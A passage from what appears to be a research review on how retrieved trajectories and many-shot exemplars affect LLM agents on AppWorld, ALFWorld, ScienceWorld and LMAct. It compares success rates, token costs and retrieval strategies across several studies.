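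The best evidence for a second trajectory in these columns is the share of scenarios with all three variants solved, which rose from 44.6% with one similar trajectory to 53.6% with the Set-BSR pair. However, that is a difference of only five scenarios out of 56, and each score has a standard error of almost seven points. Adding a second trajectory chosen by cosine similarity did not improve this measure.

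The agent also took 11.5 steps with the Set-BSR pair, compared with 21.9 with no exemplars. This is partly because the prompt requires the agent to read a function's documentation before calling it, unless an exemplar has already shown it. A trajectory that uses the same functions saves the agent those look-ups.

### The cost of the second trajectory

Going from one trajectory to two raised average token use per task by 40%, even though the agent took slightly fewer steps. Each additional trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task because the agent rereads it at every step. Over about 12 steps, that works out to about 8,000 tokens per trajectory.

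The two trajectories take up similar amounts of context, but the first removed about eight steps from the average task and the second removed about one. The second therefore offset much less of the context it used.

These token counts don't account for prompt caching. With caching at the standard multipliers, including an 8,000-token trajectory in all 12 steps would cost about 2.35 times the price of sending it once uncached, instead of 12 times. At about a fifth of the price, a small gain in consistency may be worth it.

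### Shorter exemplars: subtasks and snippets

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of making exemplars smaller. In the first, a planner split each task into subtasks, about six on average, and a separate agent carried them out one at a time. Its exemplars were trajectories of similar subtasks, which are much shorter than full trajectories, so more of them fit in the same number of tokens. Exemplars improved this agent, but it never matched the ordinary agent, even when it had more exemplars. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the plans were the problem, because the planner wrote them before seeing any of the environment.

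The other way was to add snippets, cut from the stored trajectories. After each step, the method

- compares the agent's latest thought with every thought in the pool, using BSR;
- keeps at most two matches and drops any that score below 0.85;
- cuts out the matching step and the one after it, with their actions and observations;
- puts these snippets at the end of the prompt, after the record of the current task, for the next decision only.

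The snippets take little compute because they are short and the agent reads each one once. Replacing whole trajectories at every step would take much more. The snippets also come near the end of the prompt, where language models tend to give text more weight, and they leave the cached beginning unchanged.

Snippets generally raised success, but by less than a whole trajectory did, and they didn't help when the agent already had two good trajectories. With the Set-BSR pair, the agent solved 65.8% of the normal tasks with or without snippets, and 38.7% of the challenge tasks without them versus 38.2% with them.

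Gupta and colleagues recommend using as many trajectories as possible and then adding a few snippets, but their results only weakly support both parts of this advice. They tested at most two full trajectories, and the second barely changed success. A single similar trajectory with snippets looks like the better starting point when token use matters.

### TRAD: retrieving steps by thought

*TRAD* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had already retrieved individual steps by matching thoughts. Its stored expert trajectories contained no reasoning, so it had a language model write a thought for each step, showing it the correct action.

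During a task, the agent writes a thought with whole retrieved trajectories in its prompt. It then uses the thought to find similar steps, each from a different trajectory, and adds the neighbouring steps with labels for their order. The prompt for choosing an action contains these snippets and the agent's own last few steps, but not the whole trajectories.

On the 134 ALFWorld test games, with GPT-4 and k = 2, this agent solved 96.8%. An agent that saw whole retrieved trajectories when choosing its actions solved 93.8%, and one with ReAct's fixed exemplars solved 90.6%. The gap between the first two is about four games, and about half of it came from the hardest chore, placing two objects, where success was 98% against 86% with whole trajectories. (GPT-4 did far worse with ReAct's prompts in Verma and colleagues' tests, so scores from different ALFWorld experiments are hard to compare.)

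Snippets worked better than whole trajectories here, but worse on AppWorld. AppWorld tasks may depend more on details from much earlier in the task, such as how to log in or which function returned a list, and a two-step snippet omits most of these.

The TRAD experiments also varied k, and on Mind2Web with GPT-3.5, changing it from 1 to 5 had only a mild effect on the share of correct steps. Whole trajectories often overflowed the context window at k = 5. The neighbouring steps mattered more than the number of snippets. Without them, the share of correct steps fell from 28.0% to 24.5%. Steps after the matching one helped more than steps before it, and the best setting was two following steps and none before. Gupta and colleagues' snippets, with one following step, are close to this.

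### Unseen apps, a smaller model and trained agents

On the challenge tasks, the Set-BSR pair raised success from 33.6% with the fixed trajectory to 38.7%. The gain is a third of that on the normal tasks and about two standard errors. Success rose even though no trajectory in the pool uses the unseen apps, so routines such as reading documentation evidently carry over to some extent.

The pool also helped a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. Using trajectories that GPT-4o had produced, it solved 14.3 percentage points more of the normal tasks with the Set-BSR pair and snippets than with the fixed trajectory, and it took 40% fewer steps. A developer can therefore pay for a strong model once, to build the pool, and then run a cheaper one.

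Gupta and colleagues also compared their agent with eleven agents that other researchers had trained on AppWorld, all based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Only one of them did better than GPT-4o with two chosen trajectories on the normal tasks, scoring 71.3% against 65.8%. Three did better on the challenge tasks, where the best scored 45.7% against 38.7%. Because the trained agents started from a different model, the comparison is weak evidence about whether training or exemplars work better for the same model, but it suggests that exemplars are a reasonable substitute when training is too expensive.

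### Newer models

GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark, *AppWorld*, solved about 49% of the normal tasks and 30% of the challenge tasks. Newer models do much better. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three of them with a plain ReAct agent, and also with a second agent that checks each action against the state of the apps before the action can change anything.

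| Agent | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed trajectory | 50.6% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, two trajectories chosen by Set-BSR | 65.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the checking agent | 92.3% | 84.2% |

Even Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, beats GPT-4o with its two best trajectories by 24 points on the challenge tasks. In *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark that builds on 34 challenge scenarios, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) report that a GPT-5.5 agent solved 85.3% of the original AppWorld tasks and every variant in 70.6% of the scenarios.

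An agent that already solves 88% of the tasks can gain at most 12 points from exemplars, so it cannot match the 29 points that GPT-4o gained from one similar trajectory. These scores don't show whether the newest models gain anything from a whole trajectory on AppWorld.

There is evidence that a recent model can still benefit from an exemplar when the tasks are hard enough for it. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote tasks from AppWorld, WebArena and WorkArena (a benchmark of office tasks on the web), changing details such as names, dates and files. They started from types of task that their agent solved only some of the time, to leave room for improvement. On the AppWorld tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47.1% with no exemplar, 61.4% with one full retrieved trajectory, and 71.8% with a short note written for the task from that same trajectory.

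The gain from a full trajectory varied with its length. Across the three benchmarks, trajectories of 5 to 10 actions raised success by 18.4 points, while those of more than 35 actions raised it by only 2.9. The tasks matched with long trajectories were also much harder, so length may not fully explain the difference.

The benefit also depended on how much the task had changed. A full trajectory added 26.9 points when the new task was the same as the old one, but only 2.2 points when at least four details had changed or when both the main object and the starting state had changed. In this second group, the agent reused an outdated value from the trajectory in 46.9% of the tasks. A second full trajectory would add another set of old names and dates, but Li and colleagues tested only one at a time.

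Frontier models leave little room for improvement on much of AppWorld, so the *CONTRAMEM* (2026) experiments on stored experience used three mid-tier models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.6-Flash and GPT-4.1 mini.

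## ALFWorld and ScienceWorld: up to four retrieved trajectories, and models trained to use them

Gupta and colleagues used at most two trajectories on AppWorld, where each takes up about 8,000 tokens. ALFWorld trajectories are much shorter. A collection of 336 in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) averages 12.7 actions, and each takes up roughly 1,300 tokens in a prompt, so an agent can read several at every step.

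In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) measured agents' success on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld with zero, one, two and four whole retrieved trajectories in context. They used open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters released in 2024 or 2025, mainly Ministral 3-8B.

### The pool, the query and the prompt

Both benchmarks include scripted expert programs that can play the training tasks. Ferraz and colleagues filled their pool with the experts' trajectories, 3,553 for ALFWorld and 3,589 for ScienceWorld. The experts sometimes fail, and about a fifth of the ALFWorld trajectories in the pool end without success.

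For each new task, the agent retrieves k trajectories by similarity of task description. These go into the system prompt, with successful and unsuccessful ones under separate headings. They contain only observations and commands, without thoughts. The exemplars stay the same until the task ends, which Ferraz and colleagues call static retrieval.

The instructions list the types of command that exist. Unlike some other ALFWorld set-ups, they don't list the commands that would work at the current step. In early trials, leaving these out lowered zero-shot performance by about 15%. The tests covered 134 ALFWorld games and 149 ScienceWorld tasks.

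### Success with zero to four trajectories

The table shows success rates in percent with static retrieval from the full pool. The Ministral figures are averages of three runs.

| Model | ALFWorld, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | ScienceWorld, k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 4.5 | 39.3 | 51.0 | 64.2 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.9 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
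| Qwen 2.5 7B 1M | 5.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 81.3 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 23.1 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 7.4 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5.2 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 25.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.8 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 19.5 |

For Ministral on ALFWorld, the first trajectory raised success by 35 percentage points, the second by 12, and the third and fourth by about 6.6 each. A fifth, in a separate run, brought success to 67.2%. On ScienceWorld, success stopped rising after two trajectories. The drop from 34.7% to 33.6% is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is not evidence of a decline.

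These gains are far larger than those on AppWorld because the models here solve almost no tasks without exemplars. The first exemplar helps partly by showing what a working command looks like.

### Why ScienceWorld levels off

ALFWorld has six task types and thousands of stored trajectories, so the fourth retrieved exemplar can match the current task about as well as the first. Ferraz and colleagues note that several stored tasks often get the same similarity score. Each additional exemplar then shows the same procedure in a different room, which is useful when much of the task is searching for objects.

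ScienceWorld spreads a similar number of trajectories over 30 kinds of task, and many of the trajectories are long. The step limits are based on how many steps the scripted expert needs. They start at 50 and reach 120 for boiling a substance and 150 for plant genetics. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that additional trajectories stop helping when they are noisy or conflict with each other, or when the model cannot use a longer prompt.

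Ferraz and colleagues' evidence on prompt length comes from two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The 1M version was trained further on long inputs and has a context window of a million tokens. On ScienceWorld, its success rate doubled when the number of trajectories rose from one to four, while the ordinary version's stayed at about 12%. The two versions may also differ in other parts of their training. Without exemplars, the ordinary version solved 29.9% of the ALFWorld games and the 1M version 5.2%, and Ferraz and colleagues suspect that the ordinary version had seen ALFWorld tasks in training. They conclude that the ability to handle long contexts is one plausible bottleneck among several.

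The plateau also depends on the format of the exemplars. The main experiments used JSON. On ScienceWorld, Ministral's success rate fell from 33.6% at k = 1 to 29.5% at k = 5 with plain-text exemplars, but rose from 22.2% to 38.3% with a more compact JSON. Format mattered even more for Qwen 2.5 7B on ALFWorld. It solved 83.6% of the games with four JSON exemplars and 1.5% with four plain-text exemplars, far below its score with none.

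A larger model can use more ScienceWorld trajectories. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added ten retrieved trajectories to Qwen 2.5 14B's one fixed example, and its success on 149 ScienceWorld tasks rose from 25.5% to 38.3%. They didn't test any number between zero and ten, so the result doesn't show where the gains stop.

### Match between pool and task

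To test relevance, Ferraz and colleagues divided the tasks of each benchmark into an easy and a hard group. The easy ALFWorld chores are placing an object, placing a clean object and looking at an object under a lamp. The hard ones are placing a heated object, placing a cooled object and placing two objects. The agent could then draw on trajectories from only one group. Ministral's success rates on ALFWorld were:

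| Tasks | Pool | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hard tasks | 0.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Hard | Easy tasks | 0.0% | 5.5% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Easy | Easy tasks | 8.2% | 42.9% | 47.3% | 63.0% |
| Easy | Hard tasks | 8.2% | 35.6% | 39.7% | 40.2% |

More exemplars barely helped on hard tasks when the pool held only easy ones. Similarity retrieval returns the k closest items even when none is close. Verma and colleagues had found the same with two hand-picked exemplars of the wrong type.

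Trajectories from hard tasks helped much more on easy tasks than trajectories from easy tasks helped on hard ones. Heating a potato and putting it on a table includes every step needed to put a potato on a table, whereas a simple placing task never involves the microwave. Even when hard-task trajectories were used for easy tasks, going from two to four exemplars added almost nothing. The hard-task trajectories were useful even though 38% of them ended in failure.

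On ScienceWorld, Ministral's success on hard tasks with the hard-task pool fell as k rose, from 18.0% at k = 1 to 15.4% at k = 2 and 13.0% at k = 4. Ferraz and colleagues present this as a case where more trajectories hurt performance, but there are only 64 hard tasks, so the drop is about three tasks. The published table also appears to have the two pools swapped at k = 4. For easy tasks, it lists 20.4% with the easy-task pool and 41.6% with the hard-task pool at k = 4, compared with 43.5% and 24.1% at k = 2. If the pools are swapped, the k = 4 figure for hard tasks with the hard-task pool is 17.7%, and success stayed roughly level.

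Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer example of harm from exemplars. It solved 9.4% of the hard ScienceWorld tasks with no exemplars, but 1.6%, 4.7% and 0% with one, two and four exemplars from the easy-task pool. These counts are also small, since 9.4% is six tasks.

A pool can also match the tasks but not the current version of the environment. The lettuce trajectory from ReAct, for example, ends with a "put" command, while the ALFWorld prompt in Ferraz and colleagues' study lists "move" instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the damage from such differences by giving agents ten ALFWorld trajectories written for an older set of commands:

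| Model | No retrieved trajectories | Ten with old commands | Ten with corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.4% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.3% | 69.4% | 88.1% |

The correction changed 19 of 877 lines. Cutting the uncorrected exemplars from about 15,400 tokens to 2,000 raised the smaller model's success rate by only three points, so the wrong commands did far more harm than the length. The success rate of a more recent model, gpt-5.4-mini, also dropped from 78.4% to 59.7% with the old commands. Retrieval by task description can't detect outdated commands, because the descriptions stay the same when the commands change.

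### The cost of two and four trajectories

Ferraz and colleagues made k = 2 the default for their later experiments, arguing that it gives most of the benefit while using far fewer tokens than k = 4. Their measurements for Ministral on ALFWorld can be used to check this claim. In this table, tokens per task are tokens per step multiplied by the number of steps.

| k | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per task | Tokens per task | Minutes for 134 tasks | Success |
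|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 23,500 | 46 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1,852 | 34.4 | 63,700 | 45 | 39.3% |
| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 92,300 | 49 | 51.0% |
| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 143,900 | 59 | 64.2% |
| 5 | 6,866 | 25.0 | 171,700 | 61 | 67.2% |

Two exemplars give 78% of the improvement that four give. Going from two to four uses 56% more tokens but takes only 21% more time, because the agent finishes in fewer steps. Tokens per solved task rise from about 181,000 to 224,000, but time per solved task is about the same, 43 seconds with two exemplars and 41 with four. For someone running a small model on their own hardware, four exemplars are therefore the better choice on ALFWorld. The case for two is stronger on ScienceWorld, where Ministral gained nothing from a third and fourth.

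### Retrieving once or at every step

A trajectory that suits the start of a task may be less useful halfway through. Ferraz and colleagues therefore also tested dynamic retrieval, which reselects the exemplars before every action. It compares the agent's trajectory so far with the complete trajectories in the pool and replaces the exemplars in the system prompt. The table shows success rates with four exemplars from the full pool.

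| Model | ALFWorld, chosen once | ALFWorld, every step | ScienceWorld, chosen once | ScienceWorld, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 64.2% | 63.8% | 33.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.6% | 76.9% | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B 1M | 81.3% | 68.7% | 23.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 47.8% | 26.2% | 27.5% |

On ALFWorld, choosing exemplars again at every step helped none of these models at k = 4 and lowered the long-context Qwen's score by 12.7 points. With one exemplar, it sometimes helped, raising Llama 3.1 8B from 23.1% to 32.1%. Gains on ScienceWorld were small but more consistent, perhaps because its tasks have more stages.

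Ferraz and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call context churn. The agent's earlier actions stay in the prompt, but the trajectories that prompted them disappear, so the model continues a plan without the example behind it. Ministral's success rate with four exemplars fell from 65.0% to 55.7% on hard ALFWorld tasks but rose from 63.5% to 70.6% on easy ones. Zhao and colleagues had also found that retrieving during the task was worse than choosing exemplars once.

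The agent also loses nearly all the benefit of caching, because the changing exemplars come before its own record. An average ALFWorld task with four fixed exemplars uses 143,900 prompt tokens, which at standard cache prices cost about as much as 21,000 normal input tokens. If the exemplars change at every step, almost all of those tokens are charged at full price, making the prompts roughly seven times as expensive.

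*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) retrieves snippets, as Gupta and colleagues did, but matches them by the agent's situation instead of its latest thought. It splits successful trajectories into overlapping pieces. For every step, it embeds the task description, the few steps before it and the current observation, and stores the few steps that followed. An agent in the middle of a task searches with its own task description, recent steps and observation, and gets back what another agent did next in a similar situation. The search therefore compares two texts of the same form, whereas Ferraz and colleagues compare an unfinished record with complete ones. On ALFWorld and WebArena, these pieces raised success and reduced the number of steps, even though they came from many different agents.

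### Training a model to use exemplars

An agent can also learn a type of task through fine-tuning, which is further training of the model. Ferraz and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. They trained on successful trajectories from only the easy tasks and tested on both groups.

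Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model to make each correct action a_t more probable given h_t, the task and everything that has happened so far. In ExpRAG-LoRA, as Ferraz and colleagues call their variant, the model also sees m, the block of two retrieved trajectories:

- ordinary fine-tuning maximises Σ log π(a_t | h_t)
- fine-tuning with exemplars maximises Σ log π(a_t | m, h_t)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an action. At test time, the agent retrieves two exemplars in the same way, now from a pool that matches the tasks. The success rates on the 61 hard ALFWorld games, whose chores the models had never met in training, were:

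| Model | No fine-tuning, exemplars at test | Ordinary fine-tuning, no exemplars | Ordinary fine-tuning, exemplars at test | Exemplars in training and at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B 1M | 54.1% | 23.0% | 68.9% | 91.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Ministral scored 98.6% on the easy games but only 34.4% on the hard ones. After training with exemplars, it scored 97.3% on the easy games and 88.5% on the hard ones.

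The gap between 34.4% and 88.5% overstates the effect of training with exemplars, since only the second agent had access to trajectories of hard tasks. The fairer comparison is with the ordinarily fine-tuned model that also got exemplars at test time. It scored 67.2%, so training with exemplars accounts for about 21 points. The effect is clearest in Gemma. Exemplars hardly helped it before this training, but afterwards it solved almost three quarters of the games with them.

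On the hard ScienceWorld tasks, the same training raised Ministral from 15.6% to 42.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning with exemplars at test time reached 28.1%. Gemma did not improve on these tasks.

If trajectories of the hard tasks already exist, a developer could also fine-tune on them directly. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 94.1% of all 134 games when training and test covered the same types of chore. But with exemplars, the agent can take on a new type of task as soon as someone adds a few trajectories to the pool, without retraining.

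Ferraz and colleagues then changed the pool while keeping Ministral's trained weights fixed. These are averages over three runs on the hard tasks, with two exemplars wherever the pool allowed:

| Pool | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trajectories of hard tasks | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| Only five expert trajectories per type of hard task | 83.6% | 54.7% |
| Hard-task trajectories from a 70-billion-parameter Qwen model | 90.2% | 38.0% |
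| The agent's own first attempts at the test tasks | 60.7% | 4.7% |
| Expert trajectories of easy tasks | 41.5% | 9.4% |
| No pool | 30.6% | 3.1% |

On ALFWorld, fifteen relevant trajectories helped the agent far more than 1,748 irrelevant ones. The agent's own first attempts there had all failed, but seeing them doubled its success on a second attempt. On ScienceWorld, where almost all first attempts had also failed, seeing them made little difference.

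The training also made the model depend on exemplars. With no pool, it solved 3.1% of the hard ScienceWorld tasks, whereas the model with ordinary fine-tuning solved 14.6%. This approach suits agents that will always have relevant trajectories available. *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (2025) instead uses retrieved hints only to produce better training trajectories, and the model trained on these no longer needs the hints.

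### Letting the model choose how many exemplars to take

All of these experiments used a k fixed in advance. *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to choose k themselves. Its tasks are single-answer questions about images, such as charts, diagrams, documents and mathematics problems. The model acts over several steps only while it collects exemplars.

It has four actions. It can search a pool for short previews of exemplars, read one in full, add exemplars to its selection or remove them, and finish. A separate call then answers the question with the selected exemplars in the prompt. Training began with examples of the model's own successful selections and continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The reward for a selection was

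R = r − 0.05 × (exemplar tokens / exemplar budget) − 0.02 × (search tokens / search budget)

where r is the average score of the answers, from 0 to 1. The weights on the token costs started at zero and rose to these values early in training. With the standard exemplar budget of 16,384 tokens, an exemplar of 2,000 tokens costs 0.05 × 2,000 / 16,384 ≈ 0.006. It is worth keeping only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.6 percentage points, before counting the cost of finding it.

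When the trained models could choose how many exemplars to take, they took 3.54 on average and scored 1.1 to 1.8 points higher than the same models did with exactly four. In an ablation on three of the benchmarks with Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning added 5.2 points when the model chose the number and 0.4 points when it had to take four. Li, Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from learning how many exemplars to take. Increasing the number of exemplars from four to as many as ten improved ordinary retrieval methods by at most 1.9 points.

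On those three benchmarks, the model used about 26,000 tokens per question to select 2.6 exemplars, far more than the exemplars themselves take up when answering a single question. An agent would select its exemplars once and then reread them at every step, so a careful choice could become worthwhile sooner.

The selections also helped a much stronger model that had no part in the training. Across three visual benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 72.5% with no exemplars, 73.6% with four chosen by similarity retrieval, and 77.1% with four chosen by the trained Qwen3.5-9B.

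## LMAct: up to 512 expert episodes in a million-token context

Ferraz and colleagues tested up to five trajectories on ALFWorld, and success was still rising at five. A million-token window can hold hundreds of short trajectories. In 2024 there was good reason to expect that adding more would help, because several teams had just tried many-shot in-context learning, which puts hundreds or thousands of exemplars in the prompt, on tasks with a single answer.

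### Many-shot results on single-answer tasks

The gains were clearest in classification. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested open models of about 7 billion parameters on sorting short texts into categories, with exemplars of only 20 to 27 tokens each. Raising the number of exemplars from 10 to 1,000 improved a Llama 2 model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across five datasets. Part of the reason is that ten exemplars cannot cover all the categories in a dataset like Clinic-150, which has 151.

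Other kinds of task gained less. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested 12 models with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens:

| Kind of task | Effect of more exemplars |
|---|---|
| Classification | Steady improvement |
| Summarisation | Improvement that slowed as k grew |
| Mathematics | Improvement only with step-by-step solutions and a strong model |
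| Science questions, symbolic reasoning | No consistent trend |
| Translation | Little improvement |

*Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) shows a similar split for Gemini, whose accuracy rose steadily with more exemplars on dialogue classification and knowledge questions, but not on reasoning tasks such as tracking several objects. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro classified satellite photographs 31 points more accurately with many exemplars than with ten. According to Zou and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues also found in 2024 that more exemplars generally helped Gemini 1.5 Pro on tasks beyond classification.

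Accuracy levelled off sooner for two of the strongest models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, when Bertsch and colleagues gave them between 50 and 3,000 exemplars from Clinic-150. Some of the improvement came from the models outputting fewer categories that weren't on the list.

Choosing exemplars carefully also mattered less when many fit in the context. On Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' questions, exemplars that shared words with the new question beat random ones by 51.5 points at k = 1, but by only 4.9 points at k = 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee et al., 2024) compared random selection with selection by similarity, variety or difficulty, using 64 exemplars, three models and 18 datasets. Selection by similarity was significantly better than random selection in only 5 of 54 comparisons. By the paper's measure,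 64 exemplars covered more than 80% of the range of the full dataset, however they were picked.

A model can also do some of the selecting itself. Bertsch and colleagues restricted attention so that exemplars could barely influence one another, but the new question could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the model looks up the relevant exemplars instead of combining them all into a rule.

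Zou and colleagues measured how much each task depends on such look-ups. They removed a tenth of the exemplars, either the least or the most similar to the question, and divided the first score by the second:

ratio = score without the least similar tenth / score without the most similar tenth

A ratio above 1 means that the similar exemplars matter more. The ratio was well above 1 for most classification tasks and close to 1 for mathematics and summarisation, where the model has to learn from all the exemplars. On tasks that require learning from all the exemplars, every model's score was lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000.

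Baek and colleagues also found a limit when they kept adding exemplars, repeating them after they ran out of new ones. Performance generally began to fall once the prompt took up more than a quarter of the context window.

### Six games and control tasks

*LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether many exemplars also help a model that has to act. The motivation was that models in 2024 could discuss chess in detail but often failed to play legal moves. If they had only misunderstood the prompt, many examples of expert games should have fixed the problem.

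The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, came out in December 2024 and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It has six tasks:

| Task | What the model does | Who plays the expert episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Plays a random opponent from a partly filled board | A program that plays perfectly |
| Chess | Plays the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, weakened further | Stockfish at full strength |
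| Crosswords | Fills in 7 × 7 puzzles with easy clues | A program that has the solutions |
| Grid world | Walks to a target in an empty 10 × 10 room | A program that takes a shortest path |
| Cheetah run | Sets six control values at each step to make a simulated cheetah run | A trained controller |
| Phoenix | Plays about six seconds of an Atari shooting game | A trained game-playing program |

An episode is one game or attempt, with at most 100 steps. The prompt opens with a general instruction to work out the expert's behaviour and reproduce it, but doesn't explain the rules of the game. It then gives k expert episodes, which contain observations and actions but no thoughts, followed by the current episode. Ruoss and colleagues raised k from 0 to as many as 512, depending on the task and the model.

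Ruoss and colleagues ran 100 test episodes in each setting. For each episode, they drew k exemplars at random from a pool of up to 1,000 and kept the same ones until the episode ended. No test episode started from the same state as an exemplar. If the model chose an illegal action, the program usually played a random legal one instead. For every model and task, they used one exemplar to compare four versions of the prompt, which differed in whether they listed the legal actions and whether they asked the model to reason first. The main experiment used the best-scoring version.

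The exemplars always came from the game being tested, so choosing them at random did not bring in irrelevant tasks, as it can on ALFWorld. But they did not necessarily resemble the current position.

### How the observation format sets the limit

How an exemplar presents each observation affects its length, and therefore how many exemplars fit in the context. Gemini models use 258 tokens per image. A 100-step Phoenix episode has 100 images, or 25,800 tokens before counting actions, so a million tokens can hold at most 38 such episodes.

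Limits on the number of images were stricter for other models. GPT-4o accepted 250 images in a prompt, enough for one exemplar and the current episode but not for a second exemplar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 100, so a single exemplar would have left no room for the game itself, and Ruoss and colleagues left it out of Phoenix. (They tested it on the other tasks with one exemplar only, because of its monthly usage limits.)

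Text usually takes up less of the context than images. Ruoss and colleagues give the example of a model that might fit 16 episodes as images but 256 as text drawings. The grid world came in three formats: an image, a text drawing that names all 144 cells including the walls, and a line with the coordinates of the player and the target.

The format also changed how well the models played. With one exemplar, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the target in 51% of episodes with the text drawing, 27% with coordinates and 25% with images. GPT-4o reached it in 57%, 76% and 70%, respectively.

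### Results from 0 to 512 episodes

The table gives scores with one exemplar and the trend as the number of exemplars, k, grew. In tic-tac-toe and chess, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The crossword score is the number of correct words, and the grid-world score is the share of episodes in which the model reached the target.

| Task and format | Expert or maximum | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1 | Trend with more exemplars |
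|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, text drawing | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.83 | o1-mini and o1-preview rose to the expert's level |
| Grid world, coordinates | 1 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 1.00 | Gemini models rose steadily |
| Crosswords | about 10 | 5.50 | 6.67 | 9.56 | Flat for most models |
| Chess, list of moves | 1 | −0.90 | −0.63 | −0.79 | Flat |
| Cheetah run | 37.4 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 2.1 | Best with one or two, then lower |
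| Phoenix | 459.9 | 21.9 | 10.0 | 29.0 | Flat after one |

In chess, the models lost nearly every game, regardless of the number or format of the expert games they saw. The Gemini 1.5 models chose illegal moves more often as the number of expert games increased. GPT-4o did best, using the list-of-moves format, but still lost most of its games.

Most models also solved about as many crossword clues with many exemplars as with few, while o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental got worse. This is unsurprising, because exemplars from other puzzles can show how to enter a word but rarely help a model find the right one.

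The grid world gave the clearest evidence of learning from many episodes. When the grid was presented as coordinates, all three Gemini models improved steadily with more exemplars. GPT-4o did not, and o1 was nearly perfect from the start. With images, the two Gemini 1.5 models improved. When the same task was presented as a text drawing, most models got worse with more exemplars.

In tic-tac-toe with one exemplar, o1-mini scored 0.45 and o1-preview scored 0.36. Both reached the expert's level with 256 exemplars. The Gemini models and GPT-4o did little better than random play.

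In the cheetah task, one exemplar helped every model except o1-mini. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached about half the expert's score with one exemplar. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with two, and scores fell with more.

On Phoenix, almost every model improved slightly with the first exemplar. Only the Gemini models could fit more in context, and the extra exemplars did not help. No model beat random play, because the models tended to repeat the same action. Holding down the fire button releases only one shot, so a random player, which keeps pressing the button and letting go of it, shoots far more often.

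### The replay control

Flat results like these could mean that the models cannot find the right part of a long prompt and copy it. Ruoss and colleagues tested this by giving the model one expert episode and then replaying the same episode. At each step, the model saw the next recorded observation regardless of the action it had chosen, so a mistake could not change what it saw later. They scored the model by the share of steps at which it chose the expert's action.

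Most models did well on all six tasks. The main exception was o1-mini, which failed in most settings. Gemini 1.5 Flash also could not copy tic-tac-toe moves from images, and o1-preview had trouble with the cheetah task.

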